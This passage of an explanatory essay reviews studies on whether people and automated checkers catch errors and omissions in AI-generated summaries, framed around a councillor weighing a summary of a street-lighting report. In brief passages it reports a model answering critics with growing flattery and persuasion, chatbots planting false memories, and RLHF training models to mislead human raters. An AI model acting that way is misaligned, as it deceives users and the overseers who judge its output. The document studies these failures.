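PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the average physician missed two thirds of the faulty AI-drafted replies. According to Epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Only five caught the error about a child. One physician corrected all four errors, and the other 19 "sent" at least one reply with an error in it. Even so, 90 per cent of the physicians said afterwards that they trusted the drafts, and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use.

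For each error, between seven and nine physicians sent the draft unedited. Some may have skimmed it, and others may have read it closely and agreed with it. But since 13 to 15 physicians missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. They had read it carefully enough to change something, so at least part of the problem was that they didn't notice the error.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less watchful. That is plausible, but they did not test it, because they did not vary the number of faulty drafts. They also mention overwork and the tendency to stop considering other diagnoses after seeing a plausible one.

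The figures are rough because there were only 20 physicians. If 13 out of 20 miss an error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41 to 85 per cent. The physicians also knew that no patient was at risk. Some errors took medical knowledge to find, such as out-of-date vaccination advice, which nobody could spot by comparing the draft with the patient's message. The councillor's comparison is simpler in that respect, but her source is 12,000 words long and she isn't an engineer. If she did no better than these physicians, a 20-minute targeted check would barely be worth doing when 300 minutes are at stake.

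### Readers who don't look

In ordinary work, many readers never compare the summary with its source. The physicians in the trial by Verma and colleagues often relied on the summary alone.

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* mentions a March 2026 paper on why service workers fail to validate AI-generated content. The main reason was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. This is weak evidence, because Axios doesn't give the paper's title, authors or method. The workers may have been inattentive, or they may have seen that no manager or customer would notice a mistake. In the second case, telling workers to be careful would do little, and someone would have to inspect a sample of their output.

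Readers who doubt a summary may question the model instead of checking the source. Axios also describes a Harvard study in which professionals from Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more flattery and other persuasion the model's replies contained. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who had only a model's defence of each answer did badly. A councillor who doubts the claim about the engineer would therefore do better to open the report than to ask the model whether it is sure.

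### Looking and not seeing

For *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Every participant studied a picture for six seconds, read a sentence about it one word at a time, and then decided whether the sentence matched the picture. A small Qwen model wrote two sentences for each of 60 pictures, one with a hallucination and one without.

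People judged 84 per cent of the sentences correctly. Among the false sentences, they did best on false relations between objects (91 per cent) and worst on false attributes, such as a wrong number or action (86 per cent), though chance could explain the difference. These figures are all above the overall average, so people must have done worse on the true sentences, and they seem to have rejected about one in five of them.

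When people caught a false word, their brain response was stronger than for a true word at about one tenth and two tenths of a second after the word appeared. Zhu and colleagues interpret these early responses as signs of attention. The response was weaker for false words that people missed than for those they caught. This suggests that readers often pass over an error without anything seeming odd, rather than noticing it and then dismissing the doubt. The recordings can't show whether the weaker response leads to the miss, because a moment's inattention could cause both.

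These were short descriptions of pictures, and the participants knew they had to look for mismatches. Someone reading a summary to learn what a report concluded has less reason to be alert.

### Summaries that change what people remember

The participants in the EEG study checked each sentence against a picture they had just seen. People often rely on older memories to check a summary, and reading the summary can alter those memories. For example, a doctor might review a draft note at the end of the day, or a manager might read an AI-generated summary of last week's meeting.

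Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether readers notice errors in a study at Georgetown University and the University of Washington. They adapted a 1978 experiment on the misinformation effect, in which misleading information received after an event changes how people recall it. Participants watched a 25-second animated video in which a red car comes to a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others a yield sign. One or two days later, they read a 21-sentence summary from ChatGPT, which appeared one sentence at a time, so they couldn't skim it (Centrum.cz, *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*). Half of the participants read a summary that named the wrong sign.

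The researchers then asked participants which sign had been in the video, and told them to answer from their memory of the video, not from the summary. Techno-Science reports that, among the 328 people in the analysis, 83.6 per cent of those who had read the accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8 per cent of those who had read the misleading one.

Believing that a machine had written the text didn't help. Among people with the misleading summary, 46.3 per cent were right when they believed that an AI had written it and 43.4 per cent when they believed that a professional transcriber had, a difference that chance could explain. People who trusted AI less did no better. Readers learn from a label only that something may be wrong. The participants couldn't replay the video, so even a suspicious one had no way to find out which of the 21 sentences was false.

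TecnoAndroid overstates the result when it says that the misleading summary gave more than half of its readers a false memory. About 16 per cent of people got the sign wrong even after an accurate summary, and some of those who got it wrong after the misleading one may never have noticed the sign and taken it from the text. The experiment also tested only one detail of one short scene. But a reader who has absorbed the summary's version can't use her memory to check it, whether the summary replaced a memory or filled a gap.

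The effect also occurs with written text. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which people read an article and then talked to a chatbot that slipped false details about it into the conversation. They formed false memories of the article and became less confident in what they remembered correctly. The researchers tested them straight away, so the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts.

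This affects the quick test in which the councillor has a system summarise reports she knows well. She should write down the main points of each report before reading the summary. Otherwise she may come to remember the report as the summary describes it, and pass a summary she ought to fail.

### Summaries that change opinions

A summary can also influence readers without making a false claim. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on disputed health topics. The pages had either no AI-generated summary, one that stressed benefits, or one that stressed harms. Both kinds of summary shifted attitudes in the direction of their emphasis by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

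Only summaries that stressed harms clearly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes somewhat more than summaries halfway down. Summaries that stressed benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic, as people who need a summary usually do.

Researchers in San Diego found that people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI-generated summary of its reviews than after reading a human-written summary, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

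Checking claims doesn't protect a reader against this kind of influence. The councillor can confirm the burglary figures in the report and still think the trial was about crime.

### Training for approval

Developers train most chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If raters don't notice a kind of error, the training does nothing to remove it, and may even encourage it if it makes answers more convincing. Raters without the lighting report in front of them might prefer "dimmer LED lamps reduce electricity use by 44 per cent" to a sentence that mentions 12 streets and one summer.

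In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or a program it had written, was correct. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people approved more of its output, although it was correct no more often. The share of wrong output they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passage questions and 18 for the programs.

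Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected these for one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. The mechanism is still plausible, since no training method can penalise errors that its raters overlook, but the original study is weak evidence of how large the effect is, and it did not involve summaries.

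### Reviewers who catch most errors

Some reviewers catch errors much better than the physicians did in the drafted replies. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Speech recognition tends to produce wrong words that look out of place, so these errors may have been easier to spot than a language model's. The annotators in *LongEval* also did well at spotting planted errors.

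The next table compares the share of errors that people caught in different conditions.

| Study | What people had | Their task | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | The patient's message and a drafted reply | Review and edit | 33% |
| Irons and colleagues | A model's defence of each answer | Judge each answer | about 40% |
| Irons and colleagues | The full article | Judge each answer | about 74% |
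| Irons and colleagues | Three paragraphs from the article | Judge each answer | about 81% |
| Zhu and colleagues | A picture seen moments before | Judge each sentence | 86–91% |
| *For the record* | A speech-recognition note | Review the note | about 88% |

People who judge one statement at a time, with the evidence at hand or fresh in mind, catch roughly three quarters or more of the errors. Here *L* is close to 1, so the figures are mostly estimates of *S*. The physicians' much lower figure may partly reflect harder errors, but their task was also different, since they had to get through 18 replies. The 0.9 assumed for the councillor's full check is therefore near the top of the measured range, and she would reach it only by judging the claims one by one.

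Telling readers to check for errors can help. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Some participants were told to actively monitor the report for errors, and others watched footage from an officer's body camera. The researchers described both safeguards as "largely effective", though Spearing and colleagues had called the protection only partial in an abstract for a May 2026 conference.

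The monitoring result is encouraging because monitoring takes so little effort. It gives readers something to do with each sentence, beyond the general warning an AI label provides. The councillor could do the same by marking every claim as confirmed, contradicted or not found before she votes. But the participants in this experiment had read an accurate account the day before and could compare the report with their memory of it. Someone who has never seen the source would have to open it to check the claims.

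It is less clear whether training readers would help. Shoufan and Esmaeil recommend teaching students how to verify AI output, but they didn't test this teaching.

### Planted omissions

Nearly all these experiments test whether readers notice false statements. Few test omissions, perhaps because researchers would first have to agree on what the text should have contained. The closest example is the draft reply about the child with ketoacidosis, which left out the urgent advice that the symptoms called for. Of the 20 physicians, 15 missed the omission. That was only one omission in one draft, and the physicians could see the symptoms in the patient's message.

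Sim, Eiger and Kohno counted omissions but didn't test whether readers noticed them. They had ChatGPT and Gemini each summarise two versions of the accident video five times, with instructions to include everything essential. On average, the 20 summaries left out 51.6 per cent of the details the researchers considered central. Nineteen didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian, and 18 left out what happened to him afterwards. Models may do much worse on animated video than on text, so these rates are a poor guide to summaries of reports. But readers would have trouble noticing such omissions without seeing the source. Anyone who had watched the video would notice at once that the collision was missing, while someone with only the summary would read about a red car turning at a junction and have no reason to ask whether it hit anyone.

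Readers may notice more omissions if they have something of their own to compare with the summary. In a Yale study that Axios describes, first-year medical students wrote clinical notes and then revised them using AI-generated drafts. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long symptoms had lasted, yet the quality of the students' notes generally did not decline.

The councillor can't write her own notes without reading the report, but she can spend two minutes listing what a report on a lighting trial should cover, such as cost, crime, accidents, residents' opinions and the engineer's advice. If the summary doesn't mention accidents, she can search the report for them. The list is less likely to lead her to the engineer's remark about short summer nights, because few councillors would think to ask about the season.

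## Whether automatic checkers catch the errors that matter

The arithmetic so far has given the councillor's checker an imaginary detection rate of 60 per cent and an imaginary false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Researchers measure the real rates by having people label a set of summaries and comparing the checker's verdicts with the labels. If a checker finds a share *D* of the unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags a share *F* of the faithful ones, its balanced accuracy is

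$$\text{BA} = \frac{D + (1-F)}{2}$$

A checker that guesses at random, flags everything or flags nothing has a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent. Plain accuracy is less informative because a checker that flags nothing scores well when most summaries are faithful.

### Summaries on which checkers disagree

Bao and colleagues built FaithBench to test checkers on difficult cases. They took summaries by ten models from eight families, ran five checkers on them, and kept the articles whose summaries divided the checkers most. After they removed garbled articles, 750 summaries of 75 articles remained. Eleven annotators marked the doubtful words in each summary and put them into three categories:

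- Unwanted hallucinations contradict the source, or add something that is neither in the source nor true.
- Benign ones aren't in the source, but common knowledge or reasoning supports them and a reader would accept them.
- Questionable ones are cases where people could disagree about whether there is an error at all.

The false claim about Eastmere's engineer would be unwanted. A remark that LED stands for light-emitting diode would be benign.

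The checkers did badly. The best balanced accuracy was about 58 per cent in the first version of Bao and colleagues' paper, from October 2024, and 62.3 per cent in the final version, where the best method split a summary into claims and had GPT-4o judge each one. Most of the mistakes were also of the more harmful kind, in which a checker passes a summary that contains an unwanted hallucination. These made up over 70 per cent of the mistakes for nine of the 13 checkers whose mistakes Bao and colleagues broke down.

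These scores are low partly because Bao and colleagues chose articles whose summaries five checkers had disagreed about. When checkers disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so those five were bound to score poorly. But OpenAI's o1-mini, which wasn't one of the five, reached only 61 per cent.

The same kinds of checker did much better on less selective sets of summaries. Tamber and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with the same prompt, had a balanced accuracy of 80 to 85 per cent on three other sets, compared with 62.5 per cent on FaithBench. The open version of HHEM, Vectara's checker, scored between 64 and 77 per cent on those three sets when it judged whole summaries. A checker that weak can still rank models roughly in the right order, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular summary is faithful.

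### What newer checkers achieve

FaithJudge, which shows a judge model other annotated summaries of the same article, raised the best score on FaithBench to 84.0 per cent. It caught 322 of the 396 summaries with an unwanted hallucination (81 per cent) and flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones (13 per cent). It also flagged 34 of the 84 summaries whose worst fault was benign. Its judge model, o3-mini, scored at most 68.8 per cent without the annotated examples. The councillor has no annotated summaries of the lighting report, so the lower figure is closer to what she could have expected from that model on a hard case.

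More recent models need less help. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared checkers on 12 sets of documents and claims. GPT-4o averaged 76.1 out of 100 and o3 averaged 82.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 76.8 without reasoning and 84.4 when it reasoned before its verdict, which closed about a third of the gap to 100. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 62.3 to 86.9 across the sets, so a checker's score on one type of document is a poor guide to its score on another.

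Si and colleagues also trained a small checker, FaithLens, and report that it beats o3 and GPT-5.2 at much lower cost. FaithLens explains each verdict, and its explanation could direct the councillor to the engineer's paragraph. But in training, Si and colleagues rewarded explanations that led a weaker model to the right answer, and people may respond differently. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw only a model's explanation accepted too many wrong answers, so the councillor should use the explanation to find the passage and then read the passage.

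Giving an automatic checker longer instructions seems to help less than using a better model. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared models' ratings of summaries, stories and solutions to problems with people's ratings. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the human ratings was 0.468 when the prompt only named the quality to judge, and 0.469 when it included a full scoring guide. Some smaller models gained more from the guide, and the models tested are now old.

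A checker can also score highly because the test is easy. Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained a checker for summaries of bug reports and report a score of 0.89 out of 1 in *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*. They had planted the errors in both the training and the test material, so the score shows how well the checker recognises the kinds of error they chose to plant. They found a different mix in a pilot study of real summaries, where 47.9 per cent of the segments labelled by three annotators were incomplete and 12.3 per cent contained something fabricated.

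### Whether the human labels deserve to be the standard

All these scores treat the human labels as correct, but Bao and colleagues give a reason to doubt that. When their annotators worked alone, agreement was sometimes no better than chance, and it rose a great deal after they discussed their differences. Most were specialists, yet they had missed errors that a colleague could point out.

Labels for whole summaries may also be too lenient. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators often accept a summary if most of it is right. They had five judge models rate every sentence in four well-known sets of labelled summaries, then scored each summary by both the minimum and the mean of its sentence ratings. A summary with one wrong sentence in three scores 0 by the minimum, which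 follows the strict definition, and 0.67 by the mean. The human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five judge models on two of the sets, and for three of the five on the other two.

A single false alarm brings the minimum down to 0, so an unreliable judge model could produce this pattern even if the human labels were perfect. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the judge models against hand labels for 492 sentences and found their error rates low enough to rule that out. They also looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful although all five judge models had flagged a sentence. Such summaries made up 2, 7, 14 and 40 per cent of those labelled faithful in the four sets. An annotator reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and found that 61 were unfaithful. The sample is small, and some of the errors were stray website text in the reference summaries,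 but the review shows that the labels contain many real mistakes.

Averaging is the wrong rule for the councillor. If 19 of the 20 claims in her summary are right and the other is the false claim about the engineer, an annotator who averages would pass the summary, and so would a checker tuned to agree with such annotators.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, estimated how much faulty labels distort the scores. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for hallucinations in two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C with 235 summaries and SummEval with 1,600. Two people then reviewed up to 100 cases per set where the two models and the original label didn't all agree. The reviewers saw the original label, the words each model had flagged and its reasons. The models' plain accuracy changed as follows.

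| Model and set | Original labels | After review | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, QAGS-C | 85.96% | 90.21% | 4.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, QAGS-C | 87.66% | 96.17% | 8.51 |
| GPT-5 Mini, SummEval | 88.66% | about 91.00% | 2.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SummEval | 86.89% | about 90.69% | 3.80 |

When both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C and 55 of 63 on SummEval. Most of these corrections changed the label from faithful to hallucinated, which fits the idea that the original annotators had been too lenient.

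The true gains may be smaller. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and the models' reasons could have swayed them. When they couldn't agree, five votes settled the case, two of them from the models. Atasoy and colleagues reviewed only 100 of SummEval's 242 disputed cases and assumed the rest would turn out the same. They also did not recheck summaries where both models agreed with the label, so any error missed by the label and both models still counts as a success.

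Using reference texts written by professionals instead of labels doesn't avoid the problem. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one discrepancy that mattered, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The researchers' standard was strict, since a concise note may properly leave things out, but some discrepancies were plain errors.

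Labels are more trustworthy when annotators judge one claim at a time, mark the evidence and then discuss disagreements, as they did for FaithBench. On older datasets with one label per summary, a checker that scores a few points higher than another may only be better at matching the annotators' labeling habits.

### Many false alarms when errors are rare

Even an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a checker examines 1,000 claims, 20 of which are wrong. It finds 80 per cent of the errors and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the correct claims. It would then catch 16 errors, miss four, and flag 98 correct claims, so only about one in seven of its 114 flags would mark a real error.

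With *e* for the share of claims that are wrong, the share of flags that are real, known as precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{e\,D}{e\,D + (1-e)\,F}$$

The next table gives the precision of a checker that finds 80 per cent of errors.

| Share of claims that are wrong | 10% false alarms | 3% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 75% | 90% |
| 2% | 14% | 35% | 62% |
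| 0.5% | 4% | 12% | 29% |

A checker's precision falls as the summarising model improves, even if the checker stays the same. If a council switches to a better summarising system, a larger share of the checker's flags will be false.

False alarms also add up over a summary. If a checker wrongly flags 10 per cent of correct claims, and the false alarms are independent, a summary with 20 correct claims has only a 12 per cent chance of passing without a flag. To flag no more than 10 per cent of such summaries, as the councillor's imaginary checker does, it could flag only about one correct claim in 200.

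The flags are still useful. If looking up a claim takes a minute, checking all 1,000 claims takes nearly 17 hours, while checking the 114 flagged ones takes under two hours and finds 16 of the 20 errors. But a reader who has looked up six false alarms in a row may dismiss the seventh flag without checking it.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured the same effect for programs that check citations. These programs decide whether an entry in a reference list describes a real paper and has the right title, authors and place of publication, but they don't judge summaries. The benchmark contains 2,526 entries, including invented papers, real papers with swapped authors, and titles that differ from the real one by a word or two. *HALLMARK* takes 2 per cent as a realistic share of bad entries in conference submissions. The last column below applies the precision formula to the programs'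 measured rates.

| Checker | Bad entries found | Good entries flagged | Real flags if 2% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases helped it find more bad entries but left its precision unchanged. It tended to flag a paper as soon as one database had no record of it, although each database lacks many real papers. The two-stage method in the last row sends an entry to the language model only if the rule-based program can't classify it. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger wrote that program while designing the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper limit. Even at that limit, about two flags in three would be false.

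False-alarm rates were also unstable. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2 per cent of good entries in May 2026 and 15.4 per cent in September, under the same model name. These rates don't carry over to summary checkers, whose job is easier in one respect because they are given the source. But a council should expect its own false-alarm rate to differ from a published one, and should measure it on summaries it knows to be sound.

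### Mistakes that the writer and the checker share

Critics call it circular to have one model check another, because a checker with similar training may misread the engineer's advice in the same way as the model that wrote the summary. Suppose a checker normally finds 80 per cent of errors, but misses 40 per cent of the summarising model's errors because it would make them itself. It then finds 80 per cent of the remaining 60 per cent, or 48 per cent of the total. A test on errors that researchers planted wouldn't show this drop, because no model made those errors.

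Models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. In a larger collection with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Accurate models overlapped more in their errors than weak ones, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that were wrong on legal questions picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

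Polling several models therefore helps less than it seems to. On the legal questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4 per cent of the time, but the majority vote was right only 84.3 per cent of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5 per cent). If three checkers each missed 20 per cent of errors independently, all three would miss the same error less than 1 per cent of the time. But if half of each checker's misses are errors that all three miss, at least 10 per cent of errors go undetected.

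Shared mistakes also bias the scores that judge models give. Kim, Garg and colleagues had the best model from each company grade the others, using its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers as right when they matched its own. It underrated models more accurate than itself.

Judge models may also give higher scores to text in their own style. Murugadoss and colleagues cite work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that found a clear bias in models towards their own output. The experiment by Murugadoss and colleagues suggests a possible reason. For qualities such as fluency, human ratings correlated more strongly with how predictable a text was to a model (0.51) than with the scores the model gave when asked (0.44). A model's own text is highly predictable to it, so a judge that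 rewards predictability would favour that text. These results concern the general quality of a text, and a judge that favours its own style may still catch unsupported claims in its own summaries.

Supporters of automatic checking reply that a council can use a checker from a different company and give it a narrower task. Changing company helps only a little. In the larger of the two collections Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two models with the same underlying design did so about 8 points more often. In the smaller collection, of 71 models, the difference for the same company was only 2 points.

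The better argument for a checker is that its task is narrower. The multiple-choice questions tested what models know, and models that learned from similar text will have picked up similar misconceptions. A checker that is given the engineer's paragraph doesn't need to know anything about street lighting. But two models can still misread the same text in the same way. Atasoy and colleagues gave each article to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which come from different companies. In 14 of the 84 cases where both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers upheld the label, so the two models had made the same mistake. This small count comes only from disputed cases and doesn't measure how often a checker shares the errors of the model that wrote the summary, which is the figure the councillor would need.

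### Omissions and long sources

Checkers are much worse at noticing omissions than added or altered facts. Fox and colleagues tested this by taking sound notes of medical consultations and making copies with a single fault each. They added or altered a fact in 202 copies and removed one in 293. They then measured how often a judge model scored the faulty copy lower than the original, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge setups, the results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. When the judge saw one note at a time, as it would in practice, no setup flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect notes.

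Changing the wording, taking a vote or having software optimise the prompt changed how many notes the judge flagged, but did not make it better at picking out the faulty ones. Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to look up. They got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one appears in the note. When run as a series of separate steps, this method caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the sound ones. When run as a single long prompt, it caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent, at roughly a tenth of the cost.

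Each flag from the separate steps includes the missing fact, so a reader can confirm it at once. A clean result is much less reliable. If half of all notes had such an omission, about 90 per cent of the flags from the separate steps would be real, but 44 per cent of the unflagged notes would still have an omission. Fox and colleagues also found that thresholds they had set on their benchmark didn't work on notes from commercial products, so a hospital would have to set its own. The lead author is affiliated with a company, Composo, and nobody outside the team has yet repeated the tests.

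Missing omissions seems to be a weakness of models more than of checking in general. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors. They also cite AbsenceBench, a test in which models compared an original document with an edited copy. The models were good at spotting insertions but scored an average of 56.9 per cent lower on deletions.

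Learning from past summaries may work better than asking a model what matters. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians review omissions found in summaries of 25 hospital admissions by OmitEHR and by a method that relied on language models throughout. The clinicians weren't told which method had found each omission. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 important omissions per summary for OmitEHR, compared with 3.3 for the other method. Nobody searched the full records for omissions that both methods had missed, so the share of important omissions that each method catches is unknown.

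Much of the evidence on checkers comes from short texts. Half of the passages in FaithBench have between 106 and 380 words, and the articles that Atasoy and colleagues used average under 400. A checker must search far more text in the lighting report, so its detection rate there is probably lower than on news articles, but these tests can't show by how much.

### What a clean report changes

Suppose 10 per cent of the summaries from the councillor's system are bad, and a checker flags 80 per cent of the bad ones and 10 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 summaries, it passes 20 bad ones and 810 sound ones. A summary that passes therefore has a 2.4 per cent chance of being bad, down from 10 per cent before the check.

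That calculation assumes that every bad summary contains a wrong claim. Suppose instead that half of them mislead only by omission, and that the checker flags those only as often as it wrongly flags sound summaries. It then passes 10 summaries with wrong claims, 45 with omissions and 810 sound ones, so 6.4 per cent of the summaries it passes are bad. Adding the step-by-step omission check, at the rates Fox and colleagues measured, lowers that only to about 5 per cent.

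With 600 minutes at stake, she can trust a summary if the chance that it's bad is below about 7 per cent, so a clean result from the checker is just enough to change her decision. With 3,600 minutes at stake, the limit is below 1 per cent, and a clean result from this kind of checker can't bring the chance that low. Following the summary's links wouldn't help much either, because 45 of the 55 bad summaries that the checker passed contain no wrong claims. She would do better to spend the time reading the original report, starting with the subjects that the summary doesn't mention.
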